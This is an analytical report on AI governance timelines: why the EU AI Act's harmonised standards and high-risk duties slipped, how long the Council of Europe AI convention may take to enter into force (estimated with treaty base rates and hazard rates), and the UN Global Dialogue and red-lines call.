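The Act sets requirements for providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, but rarely specifies how to meet them. For example, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for any use. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission requests and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The burden of proof then falls on the authorities, according to the Commission's FAQ.

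Providers can also prove compliance in their own way, but Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs an industry body called the AIQI Consortium, says this is more complex and costly. For some biometric systems, the lack of standards would have prevented providers from assessing their own products. They may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they have to pay an outside body to do it.

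Existing international standards could not replace the late ones. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001, helps organisations manage their use of AI, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard on the subject.

By law, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 even if no standard existed, but in practice companies needed the standards well before then. The legislators had put this prerequisite on the roadmap without linking its date to the date of the duties.

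### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards on given subjects by a given date. For the AI Act it named ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
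2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two associations, JTC 21, writes the texts. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, join through their national standards bodies, and have to reach consensus. Commission officials attend as observers, but they do not draft or vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** National bodies publish the draft, collect comments from anyone interested, and vote on it.
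4. **Formal vote.** The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies then accept or reject the final text.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. For AI it uses its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, with help from its research centre.
6. **Citation.** The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Only then do regulators presume that companies following it comply with the Act.

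The deadline in the Commission's request is for adoption by CEN and CENELEC, which comes after the fourth step. They could therefore meet the deadline and still leave companies without a usable standard for months.

### Three dates for the same standards

The Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to write them. Legislators were still negotiating the Act and did not publish the final text until July 2024, so the committee spent the first 14 of its 23 months writing standards for a law whose wording could still change.

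In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one. Its deadline was August 2026, the month the Annex III duties were due to begin. That date comes from the committee's timeline in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but a briefing from the Parliament's research service gives August 2025.

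The same timeline, from September 2025, put the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. So three months after receiving a new deadline, the committee was already forecasting that it might miss that deadline. Its secretariat gave three reasons: the subject was technically complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures, which the boards called exceptional. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in its public enquiry could be published without the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. The boards wanted the standards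 to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

### What existed by December 2026

The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the date scheduled in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. National bodies approved it in a formal vote instead of using the shortcut that skips this step. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October.

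CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 30 July, eleven weeks before it was cited in the Official Journal. Its adoption in July met the second deadline, but companies could not rely on it for a presumption of compliance until the citation in October. If the high-risk duties had started on 2 August as planned, even the fastest standard would have come too late. A roadmap author should therefore write "cited in the Official Journal" rather than "published".

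The other main standards were much further behind. Their stages in July 2026 come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Enquiry finished by July; a further vote to follow |
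| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | In enquiry until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Enquiries expected in September |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | Under development in July |
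| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only cited standard and the rest as still under development.

The Luxembourg data sheet shows that JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026. That total could mislead readers about progress on the standards, because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which do not give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act.

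### How late the standards are

CEN and CENELEC had about 23 months between the first request and the first deadline. If they adopt the remaining standards in December 2026, the work will have taken 43 months, about 1.9 times as long as planned. EN 18286 took 38 months, about 1.7 times the planned time.

The figure of 1.9 is a minimum because the remaining standards are censored milestones, whose full durations are not yet known. EN 18286 took 255 days from the start of its enquiry to its adoption. If the drafts on bias and datasets entered their enquiries in September 2026 and moved at the same speed, CEN and CENELEC would adopt them between mid-May and mid-June 2027, and the ratio would be at least 2.1. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the wait, but neither of the first two drafts to finish an enquiry skipped it.

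The ratio also depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Start | Months planned, to April 2025 | Months taken, to December 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021: CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 | 46 | 66 | 1.4 |
| May 2023: first request | 23 | 43 | 1.9 |
| July 2024: final text of the Act | 9 | 29 | 3.2 |

The slippage is 20 months in every row. May 2023 is the most natural starting point because the Commission set the deadline then. But anyone who multiplies another roadmap's planned durations by 1.9 has to measure those durations from the formal request to adoption too. Even then, the multiplier comes from a single committee with an unusually large task.

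### The law changes its dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act. The bill would replace the fixed start dates for the high-risk duties with dates that depended on when the Commission decided that adequate standards or other support existed. The Annex III duties would begin six months after that decision and the Annex I duties twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or never came, the Annex III duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028.

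Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the trigger and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. The trigger would have supplied the missing legal link between standards and duties. But companies would not have known when their duties began until the Commission acted, and the Commission could have brought the date forward or delayed it by deciding what counted as "adequate".

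Because of the backstops, the trigger could only have made the duties start earlier. For Annex III, it would have done so only if the Commission had declared the support adequate before 2 June 2027. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal 94 days after its adoption. At that pace, the standards on bias and datasets would be cited there between mid-August and mid-September 2027, too late to affect the date. The Commission might have acted sooner if it had accepted guidelines in place of some standards.

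By those estimates, companies would have only 11 to 15 weeks between the citation of the last two standards and the start of their duties on 2 December 2027. They would have less if the drafts on transparency or human oversight came even later. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains no automatic extension. It calls for the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but sets no consequence if the Commission fails to do so.

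The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after it was proposed and only six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers had adopted the final text on 29 June and published it on 24 July. If they had published it a week later, the high-risk duties would have started on their original date.

The wait between the Act's entry into force and the start of the duties grew from 24 months to 40 for Annex III, a ratio of 1.7, and from 36 months to 48 for Annex I, a ratio of 1.3. Both ratios will change if lawmakers move the dates again.

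Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Products released during the sixteen-month postponement can therefore stay outside the rules as long as they are not substantially modified.

### Late documents with and without slack

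The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to their developers' duties, also came late. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it 69 days later, on 10 July. The duties still began on 2 August, as the Act had set. Legislators had left three months between the code's deadline and that date, so developers had the code 23 days before they needed it, which was very little time to change their practices.

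The standards had far more slack, with about 15 months between their first deadline and the start of the Annex III duties, but they were delayed by at least 20 months. A code was also simpler to publish because the Commission ran the process and did not need national standards bodies to vote on the text.

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to apply. Officials missed that date and said they needed more time to consider feedback. Digital Watch, citing the news site Euractiv, called this the second missed deadline. The guidelines mattered because a company that does not know whether its product is high-risk cannot tell which standards to follow.

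The amending law requires further documents, with deadlines close to the new dates. The Commission has to publish guidelines for high-risk systems in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those systems begin. Its guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. If that guidance is delayed as long as the code was, it will appear in the second week of November.

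### A correction or a retreat

Parliament and the Council presented the postponement as correcting an unrealistic calendar. In the recitals, the part of a law that explains its reasons, they wrote that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk duties and raise costs. Danish Standards, which provides the secretary of JTC 21, similarly said that companies should have the standards before they have to meet the requirements.

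Critics saw the proposed postponement as a retreat under pressure from industry. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but the Commission proposed the postponement four months later. Shortly before the proposal, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions described the Commission's planned changes to EU digital laws, including data protection law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

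The sequence of events fits both accounts, since the standards fell further behind while companies were lobbying. The contents of the amending law are more informative. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", weakened the duty to train staff in AI, and moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. They had no reason to do this if they only wanted to wait for standards, so these changes support the critics. But lawmakers also kept the August 2026 date for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, and rejected a Commission proposal to drop a registration duty. They probably would not have made these decisions if they were simply giving in to industry.

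The standards were late whatever the lawmakers' motives, so the correction account explains why they had to change the August 2026 deadline. It explains less well why they chose a 16-month delay, which they did not derive from any published estimate of when the last standard would be ready. Another postponement after the standards were available would strongly support the critics.

Companies also influence the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to ensure more openness. The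 complaint concerned influence and secrecy, so it is not evidence that companies deliberately delayed the standards.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2024

Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, writes that the delay did not surprise many of the people involved. He describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field had seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. But he wrote this after the delay was clear, when it is easy to remember having expected it. Evidence from 2024 itself is a fairer test, and several warning signs were public by the end of that year:

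- The final text of the Act appeared only nine months before the standards were due.
- The Commission's standardisation programme for 2024 already listed a revision of the 2023 request, as the European Commission noted in the revised version. This was an ambiguous sign, because the request needed updating to match the final law anyway.
- The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that the standards had to rest on a consensus among a substantial number of stakeholders.
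- In September ETUC (2024), the European Trade Union Confederation, reported in a newsletter that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international standards bodies. The committee would have to do more of the work itself.

Past cases supported the same conclusion. A European standard commonly takes around three years to write, and three years from the first request would have been May 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 two months later, so this estimate was more accurate than both the Commission's original deadline and the detailed plans behind it, though it was still too early for the other standards.

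Smith also lists earlier EU standards that came late, including those for medical devices, machinery, radio equipment and cement. The revision of one cement standard had lasted over a decade. He chose these cases to show that delays are common, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often standards arrive on time. The radio equipment case is still useful because it shows how late standards affected the law. In 2023 the Commission postponed new cybersecurity rules for such equipment from August 2024 to August 2025 because the standards were not ready.

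A forecaster could therefore have been fairly sure in 2024 that the AI standards would be late. Predicting a change in the Act's dates was harder, because the Commission could have offered temporary specifications, or regulators could have let the duties begin and enforced them gently. Suppose she gave an 85% chance that important standards would still be missing in August 2026, and a 50% chance that lawmakers would postpone the duties if so and 10% if not. Her forecast of a postponement should have been 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 44%. Being certain that the standards would be late would have raised it only to 50%, because lawmakers might still have kept the dates.

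## The Council of Europe's AI convention and how long treaties take

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI needs five ratifications to take effect, and no one can set governments a deadline for ratifying it, whereas the duties in the EU's AI Act begin on dates fixed by statute. Governments began signing the convention on 5 September 2024, and by 23 October 2026 it had only one ratification.

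The convention sets out seven principles for the use of AI, including transparency, privacy and non-discrimination. According to the Council of Europe, parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and give people a way to complain about decisions that affect them. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. A Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, will review how well they carry out the convention.

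### From mandate to signature

Work on the convention began in 2019, when a temporary committee studied whether such a treaty was feasible. A second one, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. The Council of Europe gave it a deadline of 15 November 2023 for an "appropriate legal instrument", which EU Monitor describes as the deadline for the draft. The committee finished its draft on 15 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, four months late. Counting from the start of 2022, the work took about 26 months instead of the planned 22, or 1.2 times as long. The standards for the AI Act have already taken 1.9 times as long as planned.

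| Stage | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study begins | Temporary committee | 2019 |
| Negotiations begin | Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 2022 |
| Draft finished | Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 15 March 2024 |
| Adoption, which fixes the text | Ministers of the 46 member states | 17 May 2024 |
| Opening for signature | Governments, in Vilnius | 5 September 2024 |
| First ratification | EU | 15 May 2026 |
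| Entry into force | Any five signatories, including three member states | Not reached by 23 October 2026 |

Until September 2024 the Council of Europe ran the process and could give its committee a deadline. After that each government moved at its own pace. On the day of the signing, the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported. She gave no date, so no later event could show that the treaty was behind schedule. The committee's term ended in 2025, and it had fulfilled its mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Nobody had ratified the treaty by then.

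### One ratification out of five

A government ratifies by depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe's secretary general. Once five signatories have done so, including at least three of the organisation's member states, a three-month period begins. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, as of 23 October 2026. Ten signed on the first day, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Eleven more signed over the next 21 months, ending with Albania on 15 June 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) also gave a total of 21 signatories.

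With that count, the treaty could not enter into force in 2026. The last possible date was 1 December, which required the fifth ratification by 31 August. Even if four governments had ratified on 24 October, the three months would have ended on 24 January and the treaty would have entered into force on 1 February 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states are, but none of them has signed separately. If they continue to leave the treaty to the EU, the three ratifications must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, and any of them could provide the fifth ratification. The United States signed under Biden and seems unlikely to ratify under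 Trump.

The EU may have gone first because it already had a law to carry out the treaty. A government without an AI law has more to decide before it ratifies. Parties can choose how to treat private companies. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to them through the AI Act, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to them directly, and Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures".

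### What the studies of treaties timed

Several studies could give a forecaster a base rate for the convention, but they time different things. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured the time from the announcement of negotiations to the deal. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured the time from a treaty's adoption to its entry into force for each European country. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied investment treaties between pairs of countries, which need only two ratifications. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on intellectual property, compiled a table of the dates when well-known multilateral agreements were agreed and entered into force.

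| Source | Sample | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements, 1988–2009 | Mean 28 months of talks |
| Korula | 61 environmental treaties, 1972–1992 | Mean 4.2 years |
| Haftel and Thompson | 2,595 investment treaties, 1959–2007 | About half in force within 2 years |
| Knowledge Ecology International | 29 intellectual property agreements | Median 3.56 years, mean 4.13 |
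| Knowledge Ecology International | 21 other agreements | Median 1.86 years, mean 3.42 |

The AI committee worked for 26 months, close to the average for trade talks, although 57 states and the EU took part. Trade talks among large groups have been much slower. The first global round of tariff talks, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha round, with 153, was still going after more than ten years when Moser and Rose wrote. The AI negotiators may have been quicker because they were agreeing on principles and left each government a lot of choice in how to apply them, whereas trade negotiators bargain over individual tariffs.

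A treaty's subject also affects how long countries then take to accept it. Korula found that countries took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 years to accept those on river and marine pollution. She suggested that media attention and lobbying had sped up the atmospheric treaties. AI also gets plenty of media attention, but the convention has had one ratification in two years.

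*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) covers ratifications between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties with strong obligations, and faster to join ones that were precise or gave outside bodies a role in applying them. States with active rivals also took longer. These results are more relevant to a future treaty limiting AI development or chips than to a human rights convention. Such a treaty would probably place strong obligations on rival states, and both strong obligations and rivalry are associated with delay.

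The first 23 Council of Europe treaties after its founding statute, all from 1949 to 1959, took a median of one year from opening for signature to entry into force, based on the dates in the organisation's published summaries. One protocol entered into force on the day it opened for signature, while a convention on car insurance took more than ten years. The organisation had far fewer members then, so these dates mainly show how wide the range can be.

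### Hazard rates and a worked example

To judge what to expect from a treaty that has already been pending for two years, a forecaster needs the hazard rate rather than the median. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Doctors use the same idea for the risk of death, which is why the formula for the chance that the event has not yet happened is called a survival function.

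Moser and Rose estimated that the hazard of reaching a deal was about half as high in talks between countries from more than one region as in otherwise similar talks within a region. If talks within a region had a 4% chance of ending in a deal next month, comparable talks across regions would have about a 2% chance. Doubling the number of countries cut the hazard by about 36%.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. The chance that an agreement is still waiting after *t* years is then exp(−*ht*), where *h* is the hazard rate per year. This chance is one half at the median wait, so *h* equals the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by the median. For the 21 agreements that are not mainly about intellectual property, the median is 1.86 years and *h* is 0.373 per year. An agreement still waiting therefore has a 31% chance of entering into force within the next year. This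 is lower than 37% because the hazard applies continuously to a shrinking group of waiting agreements.

Early December 2026 is 2.25 years after the AI convention opened for signature. The chance that a treaty with this hazard would still be waiting is

exp(−0.373 × 2.25) = 0.43.

So about 43% of such treaties would not yet be in force after this long, and the AI convention is not unusually late. Measured from adoption in May 2024, the wait is 2.55 years and the share is 39%. Either start date is defensible, because the table dates some agreements from their adoption and others from the day they opened for signature.

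A constant hazard also means that the treaty's median remaining wait is always 1.86 years, however long it has already waited. Counted from early December 2026, that median falls in October 2028.

### Correcting the table

Anyone who relies on the 1.86 figure should check the dates behind it. The table lists the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as entering into force in March 2009, which is ten years too late. It lists the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention under 7 January 2004 instead of 1 July 2004, probably because someone read the European date 01/07/2004 in the American order.

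Two of the 21 agreements also have no waiting time in the table. The table gives only a calendar year for the convention on intangible cultural heritage, which took 2.5 years to enter into force. The Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements was not yet in force when the group compiled its list. It needed only two ratifications, the fewest of any agreement on the list, but took more than ten years to enter into force, in October 2015.

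Correcting the two dates and filling the two gaps leaves the median at 1.86 years, by coincidence, and lowers the mean from 3.42 to 3.25. The median is safer here because the ten-year error for the mine treaty added about half a year to the mean but changed the median by only 0.05.

The corrected dates also make it possible to test the constant hazard:

| Year of waiting | Treaties waiting at the start | Entered into force that year | Share |
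|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Third | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Fifth to seventh | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The last four treaties entered into force between their eighth and eleventh years. Under a constant hazard, 31% of the treaties still waiting would enter into force each year. The actual share starts low, probably because parliaments need time, then rises, and drops for the treaties that most governments have put aside. The constant rate happens to match the record at 2.25 years, when nine of the 21 treaties, or 43%, were still waiting. It is much less accurate for long waits, because it implies a 7% chance of waiting more than seven years, or one or two treaties out of 21, and four waited that long.

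The numbers are small, and a single treaty moves the fourth-year figure by 20 points. But the pattern matters for the AI convention, which entered its third year of waiting in September 2026. If it is still waiting in September 2027, a forecaster should probably lower the chance she gives it for the following year, whereas with a constant hazard she would leave it at 31%. Haftel and Thompson had a related problem with their much larger sample, where the effects of some causes of delay changed over time, so they had to use a model that allowed for this.

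### The treaties missing from the tables

A table of treaties in force leaves out those that failed or have not yet entered into force. This survivorship bias makes waits look shorter than they are. Korula included only treaties that had entered into force by 1992, so she left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which waited from 1982 until 1994. She compares her average with one of 5.8 years from an earlier study of 33 agreements, but those had all entered into force too. Moser and Rose included only signed trade agreements, so their 28-month figure excludes talks that collapsed.

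Haftel and Thompson's figures include unfinished cases, so they show how large the effect can be. Of their 2,595 investment treaties, 2,030 were in force by 2007, and more than 90% of those had entered into force within five years. That figure is too high to use as a base rate because it excludes the other 565 treaties, about 60% of which were already more than five years old. One, between France and Chad, dated from 1960. Brazil had signed fourteen such treaties in the 1990s and ratified none.

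Of all 2,595 treaties, only about 70% were known to have entered into force within five years. That share would rise to about 79% if every recent treaty that could still meet the five-year mark did so. An estimate based only on treaties in force would therefore overstate the chance of entry into force within five years by 11 to 20 percentage points.

The list of 21 also omits well-known failures. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years it still has not. Diallo's student paper *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (2014) found that such demanding rules are rare for human rights treaties. Only one of the 21 she sampled required ratification by particular states or groups of states. The AI convention does require three ratifications from a particular group, but any three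 of the group's 46 states will do, which is far easier than getting all 44 named states to ratify.

A forecaster should therefore treat 43% as a low estimate of the share of comparable treaties that would still be waiting. It is hard to say how low, because nobody has a full list of the treaties that governments adopted and then abandoned.

### Five linked waits

The hazard calculation treats the treaty's entry into force as one event, but the treaty's entry into force depends on five separate decisions. The forecaster can already see one of these decisions and should include it in the calculation.

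The closest precedent is the Cybercrime Convention, which also required five ratifications, three of them from member states, followed by the same three-month period. It took 2.6 years from opening for signature to entry into force. At that pace, the AI convention would enter into force in April or May 2027. But the Cybercrime Convention already had four ratifications when it was as old as the AI convention was in late October 2026. To enter into force by 1 May 2027, the AI convention would need its remaining four ratifications by the end of January.

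Another approach is to estimate a hazard, the rate at which each signatory ratifies. By 23 October 2026, the 21 signatories had gone a combined 34 years without ratifying after they signed. One ratified in that time, which gives a hazard of about 0.03 per signatory per year. At that rate, the next ratification among the remaining twenty would take 1.7 years on average, and the fourth from now would take about seven and a half, which would be in 2034.

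That estimate is too weak to put on a roadmap because it rests on one event. If the true hazard were three times as high, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of at most one ratification so far, and the average wait for four more would be two and a half years. Many signatories also signed only recently, so their parliaments may not have had time to act. But the estimate does show that the 31% chance for the coming year, taken from other treaties, is probably too high for a treaty still four ratifications short.

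Governments also influence each other. Ten of the fifteen member states that have signed are either EU candidates or part of the EU's single market through the European Economic Area. They have their own reasons to adopt rules like the AI Act, and the EU's ratification may encourage several of them to follow at about the same time. They may also all wait to see what happens to the Act's postponed duties.

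The effect of such links depends on how many governments the treaty needs and how many it can choose from. Suppose each of the fifteen has a 20% chance of ratifying by a certain date, and four of them must do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least four ratify is 35%. If they all move together, it is 20%, because either all fifteen ratify or none does. If a different treaty needs four particular governments, each with a 60% chance of ratifying, the chance that all four do is 13% if they decide independently and 60% if they move together. Real governments fall somewhere between these extremes, so a forecaster who assumes independence can put the chance too high or too low.

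### The treaty that was not in force

BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, covered the signing ceremony in Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024). The company later added a notice to the article, dated August 2025, that the convention had "crossed the ratification threshold" and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The notice listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified.

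None of this was true. The treaty could have started on that day only if the fifth ratification had arrived in July 2025, but the first arrived ten months later. More than a year after the notice, the Dutch Treaty Database showed the United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova as signatories that had not ratified. France had not signed. A second copy of Werner's article, still online in August 2026, no longer listed Moldova but gave the same date.

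A careful reader could have doubted the notice from the page itself. The notice says the convention opened for signature in May 2024, which is when ministers adopted the text, while the article below it reports the opening as news in September. The article also states the rule for entry into force correctly. But the notice gives an exact date, names countries, and comes from a company that specialises in AI rules. Someone grading the prediction "a binding AI treaty is in force by the end of 2025" could easily have found the notice in a search and marked the prediction correct.

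If the prediction had not named its source in advance, another grader could have cited the Dutch database and marked the prediction wrong. The best source is the depositary's own record, which here is the chart of signatures and ratifications kept by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. National databases and news sites copy from this chart, which can introduce delays and mistakes such as the swapped day and month in the cybercrime date.

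A testable milestone for the convention could therefore read:

> The Council of Europe's AI convention (treaty no. 225) is in force by the end of 31 December 2027. The test is the Treaty Office's chart of signatures and ratifications as of 31 January 2028.

Because of the three-month rule, the grader could record a miss four months before the deadline. If the chart shows that the treaty had not met its conditions by 31 August 2027, the treaty cannot enter into force that year.

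## The United Nations timetable and the call for red lines by the end of 2026

The United Nations can decide when its own bodies meet, but nobody can make a government ratify a treaty by a given day. In September 2025, within a few days of each other, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a yearly meeting on AI governance and a group of campaigners asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. The meeting took place on schedule in July 2026, but by early December governments had not agreed on the limits.

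The yearly meeting is a procedural milestone, the kind that is reached when a body is set up, has members, or meets. The limits would be a substantive milestone, because governments would have to accept a rule that restricts them or the companies they regulate.

### Meetings and appointments

The UN timetable began with an advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023. It recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and world leaders endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces this history and gives several of the dates below.

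| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders adopt the Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| General Assembly creates the panel and the Dialogue | No calendar date | August 2025 |
| The panel's 40 members take their seats | In time to report to the first Dialogue | By February 2026 |
| First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | July 2026 | 6–7 July 2026 |
| Panel presents its first assessment | At the first Dialogue | July 2026 |
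| Second Dialogue, New York | May 2027 | Not yet due |

UN India reported the panel's appointment, and its *From AI to ‘killer robots’* gives the exact dates of the Geneva session. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, write in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that 170 countries met in Geneva, where the panel presented its assessment. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

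The UN therefore completed every step that had fallen due, but this is weak evidence that global rules are coming. The General Assembly controlled the dates, and it attached the Dialogue to AI for Good, a yearly UN summit that already had a venue and an audience. It also gave the Dialogue a mandate that excludes negotiation, so governments, companies and researchers spend two days comparing practices and reviewing the panel's reports instead of drafting treaties. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget.

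Procedural steps can still be prerequisites for substantive ones. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who discuss those risks have no structured way to talk. They want the UN to create a formal channel between the panel and the Dialogue before May 2027. An outsider could easily check whether it does, but the channel would be another procedural milestone.

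### A 24-month plan for the Dialogue

Camelli and de Mooij work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and they published their plan in January 2026, six months before the Geneva session. They want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single negotiated framework with six annexes:

- a common way to test frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
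- a scheme to widen access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism for making national rules compatible
- a paper on how to divide the work among international institutions

The work would take place in three phases:

| Phase | Months | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 0–6 | Consultations; a map of existing initiatives; endorsement of the six annexes |
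| Exploration | 6–18 | An interim report from the chair; technical briefs from the scientific panel; written submissions |
| Synthesis | 18–24 | A first draft; a negotiating text; a final Roadmap for the General Assembly |

The order makes sense because each phase produces material that the next one needs. The timing is less clear, because Camelli and de Mooij do not say when month zero is. If it was January 2026, scoping ended with the Geneva session, exploration will end in July 2027 and the General Assembly will receive the Roadmap by January 2028. But they also describe the process as spanning the first two Dialogues, and the second, in May 2027, would fall in month 16, before synthesis begins. To finish by May 2027, the process would have had to start in May 2025, three months before the General Assembly created the Dialogue.

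The schedule also has no milestone for a decision that its last phase depends on. That phase needs a negotiating text, but the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, so the General Assembly would have to open negotiations or change the mandate. That decision is probably the hardest step in the plan.

If the timetable began in January 2026, its first phase has ended. The easiest output to check is governments' endorsement of the six annexes, which probably did not happen. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora do not mention the annexes in their account of Geneva, and in September they were still asking the UN to develop a common baseline for safety. The panel has made some progress on the second phase. On 22 November it published a brief on building countries' AI capacity, which fits the annex on access.

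### The call for red lines

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in New York. A red line here is a ban on any AI use or behaviour too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. They leave the final choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

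More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed the call at its launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. More than 300 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and over 90 organisations have now signed. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

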